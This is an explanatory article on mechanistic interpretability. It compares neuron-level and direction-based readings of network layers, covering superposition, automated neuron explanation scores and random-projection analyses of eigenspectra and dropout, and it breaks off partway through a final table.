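# Combining neuron-level and direction-based methods to interpret neural networks

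## Neurons, directions and the code of a layer

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous list. Training sets the weights used in these computations, and nobody decides in advance what each number in the middle layers will represent. Interpretability research tries to work this out after training. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this research, studies how the internal computations produce the network's behaviour.

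A layer's activation vector, h, is the list of numbers the layer produces for one input. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer has one such vector per token. Researchers can study a single entry of h, called a neuron, by collecting the texts on which it is large. They can also pick a direction, a unit vector v with as many entries as h, and study the dot product v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …, a weighted sum over all the neurons in the layer. A neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Neither choice is mathematically better, and which one is easier for a person to understand depends on the layer's code, the pattern of activations by which it represents its input.

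### The MLP block and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The description of them in a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token starts out as a vector x. Each block of the network computes something from x and adds the result back in, and the running sum is the residual stream. Attention blocks move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP blocks (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on one token at a time, in two steps:

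h = σ(W₁x + b₁), and then x becomes x + W₂h + b₂.

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. The simplest σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. These formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling of x before each block, because researchers can fold most of it into the weights. The neurons are the entries of h, after σ, and there are typically about four times as many of them as entries in x. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLP blocks.

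For a single neuron i, the two steps are to compute hᵢ = σ(rᵢ·x + bᵢ) and then add hᵢwᵢ to the stream, where rᵢ is row i of W₁ and wᵢ is column i of W₂. Each neuron therefore has two directions, both in the residual stream rather than in the larger space that contains h. In the field's usual terms, the neuron "reads" along its input weights rᵢ, since only the part of x that lies along rᵢ affects it, and "writes" its output weights wᵢ, scaled by its activation. In a model's last MLP block, one can trace what a neuron writes through to the scores for the next token, because its effect on them is close to a linear function of its activation.

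A direction v that mixes neurons is harder to describe in terms of the input x. The value v·h is a weighted sum of neuron responses that have each already passed through σ, and in general no single dot product with x reproduces it. The effect on the output is still simple, because moving h one unit along v changes the stream by W₂v.

Many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, g and r, and its activation is r·x times a smoothed ReLU of g·x. Because r·x can be negative, the neuron can subtract its output weights from the stream as well as add them. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, used only the weights of 12 gated models to compare what neurons read with what they write. In the early-middle layers the two directions tended to agree, so a neuron that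 detects, say, that "review" is a likely next word strengthens that signal. In later layers the directions tended to be opposed, so neurons weaken what they detect. A list of texts that activate a neuron would not show this difference.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Some neurons represent a single thing, but in language models these seem to be the minority. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that changing the neuron's activation changes the model's behaviour with respect to both concepts, which rules out a neuron that activates for cars when nothing later in the network uses that information.

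Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons. It assumes that each feature, a property of the input that the network represents, has its own direction in activation space. The activation h is then roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Superposition means that a layer of dimension n "may linearly represent many more than n features" (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2026).

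This is possible because the directions need only be nearly perpendicular. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in a layer of 3,072 neurons typically have a dot product of about 0.02 in size. When one feature is active, every feature whose direction is not quite perpendicular to it appears slightly active too, an effect called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, few are active together and the interference stays small enough for a nonlinearity to filter out.

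In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in small networks trained to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them, with a ReLU at the output. When all the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Linear networks, without the ReLU, never stored more features than they had dimensions.

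That shows that superposition can occur. It is harder to say whether it does in large language models, and Barez and colleagues still listed it as a hypothesis in November 2026. The residual stream offers at least one reason it might occur. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in their 2021 framework that, halfway up a 50-layer transformer, there are about a hundred times as many neurons below the stream as it has dimensions, and as many again above. Everything that passes from the lower neurons to the upper ones must go through the stream.

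If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in several features, so superposition implies polysemanticity. But polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. Suppose a gated layer has two neurons and two features, one along (1/√2, 1/√2) and the other along (1/√2, −1/√2). The features are at right angles, so they don't interfere with each other, and projecting onto the two directions recovers both exactly. Yet each neuron responds to both features, because the feature directions are at an angle to the neuron axes.

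Noise can have a similar effect. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) considers dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Switching off a feature's only neuron loses the feature, but if the feature is spread redundantly over several neurons, the rest of the layer can compensate. Dropout therefore favors spreading features out, even when the network has neurons to spare. Marshall and Kirchner accordingly treat a superposition code as a special case of a polysemantic one. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arise even though features do not outnumber neurons.

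Some neurons may appear polysemantic only because of how researchers count concepts. A neuron that is active for both "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside may be compressing two meanings, or it may just detect the word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses with pairs that used different words in the same sense. In all nine transformers they tested, the active neurons overlapped more when the sentences shared a word. In Llama-2-70B, the largest, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for different words in the same sense. This effect does not account for all polysemanticity. When they corrected a standard polysemanticity score for it in GPT-2, about 10% of the neurons that the score had flagged, averaged over layers, no longer counted as polysemantic.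 They regard this figure as a lower bound.

### Privileged bases

People expect neurons to mean something because σ makes the neuron basis privileged. A basis is privileged if the architecture or the training makes its axes different from rotated versions of them, and σ does this by acting on each neuron separately.

The axes of a ReLU layer matter because rotating them changes the function the layer computes. Suppose the values just before the nonlinearity are (1, −1). The ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the values by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1).

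The individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no special meaning. If someone rotates every residual stream vector x, and rotates the weights that read from and write to the stream to match, the model's outputs stay exactly the same. The architecture therefore does not set any coordinate apart from any other direction, which is why Elhage and colleagues saw little sense in studying the coordinates one by one. Training may still favour some axes, however, and Anthropic noted in March 2023 that real models do not quite behave as the theory suggests.

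A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes another toy network, with ten features, five neurons and a ReLU on the neurons themselves. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. As the features became rarer, the neurons represented more of them. When each feature was present 4% of the time or less, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and no neuron represented only one feature.

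### Three features in two neurons

The smallest case of superposition that is worth working through has two neurons and three features, with directions f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (1/√2, 1/√2). If the features are present with strengths s₁, s₂ and s₃, the activation vector is

h = (s₁ + s₃/√2, s₂ + s₃/√2).

So neuron 1 gives the strength of the first feature plus 0.71 times that of the third, and neuron 2 does the same for the second and the third. Both are polysemantic, and the third feature has no neuron to itself. A projection onto its direction gives

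f₃·h = s₃ + (s₁ + s₂)/√2,

which contains the third feature at full strength, but also 0.71 times each of the others.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Projection onto f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ at strength 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| f₂ at strength 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| f₃ at strength 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| f₁ and f₂, each at strength 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| f₃ at strength 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

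To measure how much other features interfere with a given feature, Elhage and colleagues square its dot product with each of them and sum the results. For f₃ the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. They note that once the sum reaches 1, some group of other features can activate a direction as strongly as its own feature does. In this example, f₁ and f₂ at 0.71 each produce the same h as f₃ alone. For f₁ and f₂ the sum is only ½ each, because they are perpendicular to each other.

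The last two rows of the table have the same activation vector, so no choice of direction can separate them. The vector contains only two numbers, which are not enough to determine three unknowns. An assumption about the code can help us choose between the two explanations. If features are sparse, one feature at strength 1.41 is a more likely cause than two features active at the same time.

Training can produce nearly this code. In the ten-feature toy network, over a middle range of sparsity, three of the features shared two neurons. Apart from scale, their input weights were (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). After the ReLU, those become activations along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the three directions of the example. To recover the first feature, the network projects onto (1, −1) again rather than (1, 0). This gives 1 for the first feature, −1 for the second and 0 for the third, and the output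 ReLU removes the −1. There is then no interference as long as only one of the three features is present. If the first two occur together at equal strength, they cancel before they reach the neurons, and both are lost. The best direction for reading a feature can therefore differ from the direction of its activation, and a researcher who projects onto the activation direction may find interference that never reaches the output.

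In this example, someone who knows the three directions in advance can choose sensibly between a neuron and a projection, but nobody has that knowledge in a real model. Neurons have the advantage of already being there, and in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that they are as sparse a basis as the directions picked out by a sparse autoencoder, which is a separately trained network. Directions can reach features that no neuron isolates, provided the researcher finds the right ones. Marshall and Kirchner suggested using random projections and single neurons "in tandem", which seems an odd choice because a random direction will be nearly perpendicular to almost any given feature. What does a researcher learn by reading a layer both ways that one way would miss?

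## How single neurons are explained and scored

Comparing neurons with directions requires a measure of how well a person can understand each. The usual measure is the explanation score. A language model predicts a unit's activations from a verbal explanation of the unit, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the score in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write and test an explanation for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

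### Explaining, simulating and scoring

For each neuron, Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly. GPT-4 received texts from this set, with each token's activation marked on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short explanation such as "days of the week". The team also tried random texts at this step, but strongly activating texts led to better explanations, according to a summary by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*.

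GPT-4 then served as a simulator. It received the explanation and a new text without activations, and predicted the activation on each token. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the simulator gives a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the simulated activation is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

The last step compares the two sets of activations. If a is the neuron's real activation on a token and s the simulated one, the explanation score is

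score = mean[(a − ā)(s − s̄)] / (sd(a) · sd(s)),

where the mean runs over all tokens in the scoring texts, ā and s̄ are the averages of a and s, and sd is the standard deviation. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. It is 1 if the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Doubling every simulated activation would not change it.

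Because GPT-4 both writes the explanations and uses them to simulate the neuron's activations, an explanation could in principle score well but mean something else, or nothing, to a person. Bills and colleagues checked this with human judges, who tended to prefer the explanations with higher scores.

They also proposed an ablation score, which depends on the model's output. To compute it, researchers overwrite the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, run the rest of the model, and see how much the predictions for the next token change:

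ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s), m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ), m(x))].

m(x) is the model's next-token probabilities on a text x. In m(x, n = s), neuron n's activations are replaced by the simulated ones, and in m(x, n = μ), they are replaced by the neuron's average activation at every token. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is averaged over the tokens of a text, and E is the average over texts. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations leave the model's output unchanged. A score of 0 means that they preserve the output no better than the neuron's average activation does. The simulated activations must first be rescaled to the neuron's real range, because their scale affects the score.

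Atkinson and Feucht call the ablation score the gold standard, but it requires a lot of computation. Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

### The choice of scoring texts

Both scores depend on which texts the researchers use. Bills and colleagues reported some results on random texts alone and others on a mixture of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron. They used the mixture for two reasons. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain no activation to predict. Also, a polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation, and they wanted to know how well the method would work if someone solved that problem.

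The two kinds of sample can give very different results for the same explanation. Suppose, for simplicity, that each text is a single token, and that a neuron's activation is 10 on texts about snow, 4 on texts about dogs and 0 on everything else. If one text in 1,000 is about snow, the 20 strongest texts out of 50,000 will all be about snow. GPT-4 will explain the neuron as "snow", and the simulator will predict 10 for snow and 0 for the rest.

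| Subject of the text | Texts per 1,000 | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Dogs | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Anything else | 979 | 0 | 0 |

On five of the strongest texts and five random ones, the explanation has about a 90% chance of a perfect correlation of 1, because that is the chance that none of the random texts is about dogs. Even with one dog text among them, the correlation is 0.97. Over all 1,000 texts, it is only 0.49. The ablation score would be even lower, about 0.22, assuming the change in the output grows with the square of the error in the activation.

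A small random sample would not have revealed this either. A sample of 100 random texts usually contains none about snow, so the simulated activations are all zero and the correlation is undefined. Scoring on random texts therefore requires a large sample, whereas ten texts are enough for the mixture. But the mixture mostly measures how well "snow" fits the neuron's strongest activations, which GPT-4 used to write the explanation.

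Most of the scores were low, with an average of 0.151 according to Choi and colleagues. Scores were lower in the later layers of GPT-2 XL, and also when Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger models. Scores rose slowly as the explainer model got larger. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that would be easier to explain than neurons. On its project page, OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, but said that most of these were not very interesting.

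OpenAI also pointed out that these explanations describe only the inputs that activate a neuron. A neuron active on full stops might raise the probability of a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would get the same score in both cases.

### Testing the best explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests whether explanations with high scores are accurate, using a random sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fit the explanation.

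On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the items that fit their explanations (the precision), and only 50% of the items that activated them fit the explanations (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. It fell to zero when Huang and colleagues paired the explanations with random neurons, so the explanations did contain information about their own neurons. Higher explanation scores did not go with higher F1 scores in this sample (the correlation was −0.1), but the explanation scores were all between 0.8 and 1, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

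Some of the errors suggest a better explanation. The neuron for "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it tended not to activate on days that did not follow "on". Another neuron, which GPT-4 had explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active on words like "major" and "significant". Huang and colleagues found such antonyms for at least six of the 100 explanations they inspected by hand. Most of the other unexpected activations formed coherent concepts unrelated to the explanation, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

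The explanation score misses such errors because it uses so few random texts. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". The score only reflects the error if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If one text in 1,000 contains it, that happens about 0.5% of the time. EleutherAI, a research group, similarly objects that an explanation can get a high score even when it is too broad, such as "the word stop" for a unit that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

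This test was strict because it counted any activation above zero as active, so a faint response counted as much as a strong one. OpenAI had said only that a score of 0.8 means the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations. The low recall is good evidence that the explanations do not describe all of a neuron's activations, but weaker evidence that they misdescribe the strongest ones.

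Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the output as their explanations imply. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, copying their activations from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team ran such tests for numbers, verbs, locations and a few other common concepts, covering about 80,000 explanations in total.

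They compared three ways of choosing which neurons to change: at random, by the score of the relevant explanation, and by how closely each neuron's activation followed the relevant words. Choosing by explanation score worked about as well as choosing at random on every task except numbers. Choosing by activation worked much better. In the first layer, changing the top 20% of neurons by this ranking produced 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer. Changing a single neuron did not change the answer on any task.

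I̶t would be a mistake to hold that last result against the explanations.

If hundreds of neurons share a concept, each has little effect alone, no matter how good its explanation is. The comparison between the rankings is more damaging, although the activation ranking had an advantage because it used the test inputs themselves.

### Activations below the top

The snow and dogs example above is based on a real neuron in a late layer of the image classifier ResNet-50. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that images of snow and skiing activate this neuron most strongly, while images of dogs and similar animals activate it more weakly. Explanations from earlier methods had mentioned the snow but left out the dogs.

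This matters only if the lower activations affect the network's output. To find out, Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron to zero, one at a time, and recorded how accuracy and loss (the error that training minimises) changed on each test image. They then added up the size of these changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
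|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.2% has almost eight times the effect of an average image, so looking at those images first is reasonable, but they are too few to account for much of what the neuron does. One earlier method based its descriptions on the top 15 images.

Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead. The simulated activation for an image x is

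s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …,

where P(c|x) is the probability that concept c is present in the image, taken either from human labels or from a model that matches images with text. They fit the weights to the neuron's activations over its whole range, using a method that favours few concepts, and then add concepts one by one, up to ten, for as long as the predictions keep improving enough. In the snow-and-dogs example, "10 × snow + 4 × dogs" would predict every activation correctly.

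For the late layer of ResNet-50, these explanations reached an average correlation of 0.38 on images not used for fitting, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. The ablation score rose from 0.02 to 0.07, which is still very low. Oikarinen and Weng believe that much of the remaining gap exists because the neurons have no simple explanation, but they say their explanations or their simulator may also be at fault.

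These results come from image networks, and the shares in the table may be different in a language model. The low ablation scores have a parallel in language models, where Bills and colleagues found that most of their explanations scored close to zero on random texts. A weighted sum would not solve every problem with language neurons. The "days of the week" neuron seems to respond only when the word "on" is followed by a suitable word. A sum of separate concepts cannot express that combination unless the combination is itself on the list of concepts.

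### Trained explainers and agents

More recent systems keep the basic procedure but use better models. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because these gated neurons can have negative activations, they described each neuron's highest and lowest activations separately. For example, one neuron has high activations on phrases such as "east coast" and low activations on places in the Pacific Northwest.

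Choi and colleagues fine-tuned one model, the explainer, to write descriptions of neurons and another, the simulator, to simulate activations. The explainer writes 25 candidate descriptions per neuron, and the simulator's predictions determine which one to keep. Five descriptions of one neuron had scores ranging from 0.01 ("specific terms related to technical information or official documentation") to 0.86 (word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB"). The procedure cost about $0.046 per neuron, or about $21,000 for the model being explained.

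On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. These scores depend partly on the trained simulator. With an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the averages were only 0.38 and 0.34. The model under study and the texts also differed from those of Bills and colleagues, so the rise from their score of 0.151 is not entirely due to progress.

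The scoring texts were again mostly ones that strongly activate the neuron, with 20 of these for every five random texts. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions do not represent a neuron's full range, and that the behaviour they want to understand sometimes depends on activations below the highest ones.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron several descriptions. One AI agent lists everything that the texts that strongly activate the neuron might have in common, a second splits the list into single conditions, and a third groups similar conditions. A fourth then rewrites each group's description several times, with access to the scores of its earlier attempts. OpenAI had already found in 2023 that GPT-4 could improve its explanations by looking for counterexamples and revising.

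Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B received about five descriptions each, while neurons in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, received between two and three. Rewriting the descriptions raised the average score by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer that Liu and colleagues tested. They aim to score each description against its own group of texts, which is easier than matching the neuron's behavior as a whole. Because all the texts come from the top of the neuron's activation range, a neuron that activates at 10 for snow and 4 for dogs could still get several descriptions of snow.

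Researchers can also train a model to describe a unit without showing it any texts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) insert a direction from the residual stream into the explainer's input as if it were a token, and the explainer describes it in words. They trained on directions from sparse autoencoders rather than on neurons, and early attempts with other parts of the model did not work well. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.45 on its own directions, compared with 0.41 for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size. The existing descriptions that both models learned from scored 0.43.

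### Describing the effect on the output

A description of what activates a neuron may reveal little about what the neuron does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active on texts about business and financial competition and makes words related to war more likely. The unit's inputs and its effect on the output together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

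They tested two ways of describing the output side. The one that needs less compute multiplies the vector that a unit writes to the residual stream by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into token scores. This single matrix multiplication gives a list of the tokens that the unit promotes or suppresses most. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) also derives descriptions from a neuron's weights. The other method holds the unit at a high activation while the model reads 32 random passages, and records which token scores change most. In both cases, a language model then turns the list of tokens into a description.

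Gur-Arieh and colleagues evaluated the descriptions on neurons and sparse autoencoder directions in four language models. For the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model containing it wrote text, did the same with two random units, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of texts matched the description.

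Descriptions from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and descriptions from output tokens did better on the output test, sometimes by as much as 30%. Combining all three methods gave the best results overall, but the procedure of Choi and colleagues did slightly better on the input test for neurons, probably because it selects descriptions for that purpose. Neither test is very demanding. The input test does not measure how large the difference in activation is, and a judge who guesses will pass a third of the descriptions on the output test. Amplification may also push a unit far beyond its normal range, where its effect could differ.

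Few studies so far have tested descriptions against a unit's effect on the model's output. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists ten studies that scored descriptions by correlation with a simulator and three that intervened on the unit and looked at the output. Feldhus and Kopf also note that a high simulation score may be due to the simulator's skill at spotting patterns. One of the three intervention studies, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that scoring the effects of an intervention can account for units that the other methods fail to explain.

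Several systems from 2026 describe what activates a neuron separately from how it affects the model's output. *ADAG* (2026) uses one prompt to describe the texts that activate a neuron and another to describe the continuations that the neuron makes more or less likely. *From Input to Output* (2026) adds a third description of how the two are linked, and an agent tests and then revises all three. In its example, a sparse autoencoder direction is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", so the third description is that mentions of cats push the model towards affectionate language.

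*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The model that writes the description receives up to 100 passages, each with the real next token and the three most likely predictions before and after the group is removed. The description has to cover what the group does, what a typical passage looks like, and what happens to the prediction without those neurons.

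## What random projections show about a layer

An explanation score applies to one unit at a time, so low scores don't show whether the layer as a whole has a simple code. Marshall and Kirchner therefore start with the whole layer. They measure how much its activations vary along different directions, then pick random directions and track how the activation along each one changes as the input changes smoothly. They developed this method on an image model, using ideas from neuroscience, and then applied it to GPT-2 XL.

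### The eigenspectrum

The first step is to record the layer's activation vectors on many inputs and compute their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair. Its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … are the layer's principal components. u₁ is the direction along which the activations vary most, u₂ is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to u₁, and so on. The eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along these directions and together form the eigenspectrum.

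Eigenspectra often roughly follow a power law, in which the variance of the kth component, λₖ, is proportional to k^α. If α is −1, for example, the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first. A power law is a straight line with slope α on log-log axes, and Marshall and Kirchner fit this line with a method that is robust to outliers. They use only components 10 to 50, so the exponent describes 41 components of a layer that may have thousands. Over that range, the variance falls by a factor of about 3 if α is −0.7, 5 if it is −1, and 11 if it is −1.5.

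Other researchers use measures based on every eigenvalue. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) uses the participation ratio, (Σλₖ)²/Σλₖ², which equals n if n components have equal variance and the rest have none. A few large eigenvalues can dominate this ratio, so the study also uses an entropy, which gives more weight to the long tail of small ones. *NerVE* (2026) applies four such measures to the MLP blocks of language models, before and after the nonlinearity.

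A steep spectrum means that a few directions account for most of the variance. The code is then redundant, because a few numbers are enough to predict most of what the layer does. In a flat spectrum all directions vary equally, and the layer can carry more information. If C is the capacity of the densest possible code in a layer of m neurons, Marshall and Kirchner estimate the capacity of a power-law code as

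C_α ≈ C − |α| m log(m/e).

The derivation assumes that the first component uses all its available bits and that component k has a range k^α times as wide as the first's, so it loses |α| log k bits. Adding up these losses gives the formula. For m = 1,000 and α = −1, the average loss is 8.5 bits per component. But k^α is the component's variance, and its range should scale with the standard deviation, k^(α/2). This halves the average loss to about 4.3 bits, though steeper spectra still mean lower capacity.

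The eigenspectrum detects only linear redundancy. Suppose two neurons carry independent random bits, and a third is 1 when exactly one of the first two is 1. Any two of the values determine the third, so the code is redundant. But no two neurons are correlated, and the spectrum is flat.

The spectrum also does not depend on the neuron axes. Rotating all the activation vectors can turn neurons with one feature each into polysemantic ones, but it does not change any eigenvalue, so α cannot show whether neurons are polysemantic.

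Marshall and Kirchner's image model was an autoencoder based on the classifier ResNet-18. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. In the first layers, α was just below −1, about the same as for natural images. It rose above −1 in the middle layers and fell to −1 or lower in the last ones, so the code was least redundant in the middle of the network. In the later layers the spectrum was far from a straight line, so α summarizes it only roughly.

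It isn't clear how they trained this model. Their results section describes training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without dropout, but their methods section describes a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, with a dropout rate of 20%. The difference matters because dropout changes α.

### Dropout and error correction

The advantage of a redundant code under dropout grows with the number of layers. Suppose each of N layers switches off a random fraction D of its neurons, and the code has no redundancy. The first layer loses a fraction D of the information, the second loses the same fraction of what is left, and the capacity after N layers is about

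C(1 − D)^N.

At a dropout rate of 20%, only 11% remains after ten layers.

A redundant code can avoid this cumulative loss. In the simplest one, three neurons carry the same bit, so a layer loses the bit only if it drops all three, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. If each layer copies the surviving value back onto three neurons, lost copies do not accumulate, and the bit has a 92% chance of getting through ten layers, compared with 11% on a single neuron.

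Repetition is wasteful, since it uses three neurons for one bit. Better codes spread many bits over many neurons at once, and Marshall and Kirchner argue that with such a code the capacity stays near

C(1 − D)

however many layers there are. For a single layer, they prove this by comparing dropout to an erasure channel, a standard model in information theory of a connection that sometimes loses a symbol but never alters one. The receiver of an erasure channel knows which symbols are missing. A dropped neuron outputs zero, which could also be a real activation, but a code that never uses zero avoids the confusion at very little cost.

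For many layers, the result depends on what happens between them. *Coding Schemes for Line Networks* notes that in a row of erasure channels, the points in between must process the information, not just pass it on, to reach full capacity. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Upper Bound Scalability on Achievable Rates of Batched Codes for Line Networks*, show that if each channel loses a symbol with probability ε and the code works on blocks of n symbols, the achievable rate over L channels is at most proportional to (1 − εⁿ)^L. For a fixed n, this bound falls exponentially with L, but with hundreds of neurons in a block it falls far too slowly to matter.

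The C(1 − D) figure is therefore possible in principle, provided that every layer can repair the code. A real layer has to do this with one set of weights and a simple nonlinearity, while also computing something useful. Marshall and Kirchner tested whether training can find such a solution by training a very deep network only to preserve its input under dropout. They estimated that the information each layer retained about the input did not decay exponentially with depth. Because the network had no other task, this shows only that networks can learn error correction in some settings.

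In the image autoencoder, higher dropout rates generally led to lower values of α. At a rate of 20%, α stayed close to −1. In the middle and later layers, more dropout also gave the spectrum a more step-like shape, with high variance up to some component and then a drop. A linear error-correcting code would produce a sharp step. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons that holds ten copies of each of 100 independent signals has 100 equal eigenvalues and 900 zeros. The observed drop was more gradual. Marshall and Kirchner suggest that the learned code is partly nonlinear, but they did not identify it.

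### Random directions and the average action

The second part of the method uses a stimulus that changes smoothly. A dot moves around a circle, and the network processes each frame as a separate image. For each layer, Marshall and Kirchner draw three random vectors whose entries have variance 1/m, which makes each vector about one unit long. The dot products of these vectors with the activation vector give three numbers per frame, and as the dot moves, they trace out a curve z(t) in three dimensions. The action of the curve is

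E = ½ ∫ ‖ż(t)‖² dt,

where ż is the velocity of z. In practice, they add up the squared distances between successive points and average the result over 1,000 random projections. A low average action means that small movements of the dot lead to small changes in the projection.

They then link the average action to the eigenspectrum by the formula

⟨E⟩ = ½ Σλₖ ≈ ½ ζ(−α), where ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ….

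The infinite sum converges only if α is below −1. Marshall and Kirchner conclude that spectra steeper than this produce smooth curves, while for shallower spectra the action "grows without bound" and the curves are discontinuous.

The derivation has some problems. The check that follows is original here and does not come from their paper.

The paper defines the action by the speed of the curve, but its proof starts from ½⟨‖z‖²⟩, which measures how far the curve lies from its average position. Shuffling the frames would leave the set of activation vectors unchanged, along with their covariance and eigenvalues, but the curve would jump back and forth and its action would be much higher. A formula that contains only the eigenvalues therefore cannot give the action.

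The proof also loses a factor. A random vector of length 1 has, on average, a squared dot product of 1/m with each principal component, so it picks up 1/m of that component's variance. With three random vectors, the correct result for the quantity in the proof is

½⟨‖z‖²⟩ = (3/2m) Σλₖ.

The table shows what difference this makes, with the largest eigenvalue set to 1.

| α | Width m | Sum of eigenvalues | ½⟨‖z‖²⟩ with the factor | Share of variance in first ten components |
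|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 1,000 | 24 | 0.036 | 17% |
| −0.7 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.0075 | 8% |
| −1.5 | 1,000 | 2.55 | 0.0038 | 78% |
| −1.5 | 10,000 | 2.59 | 0.00039 | 77% |

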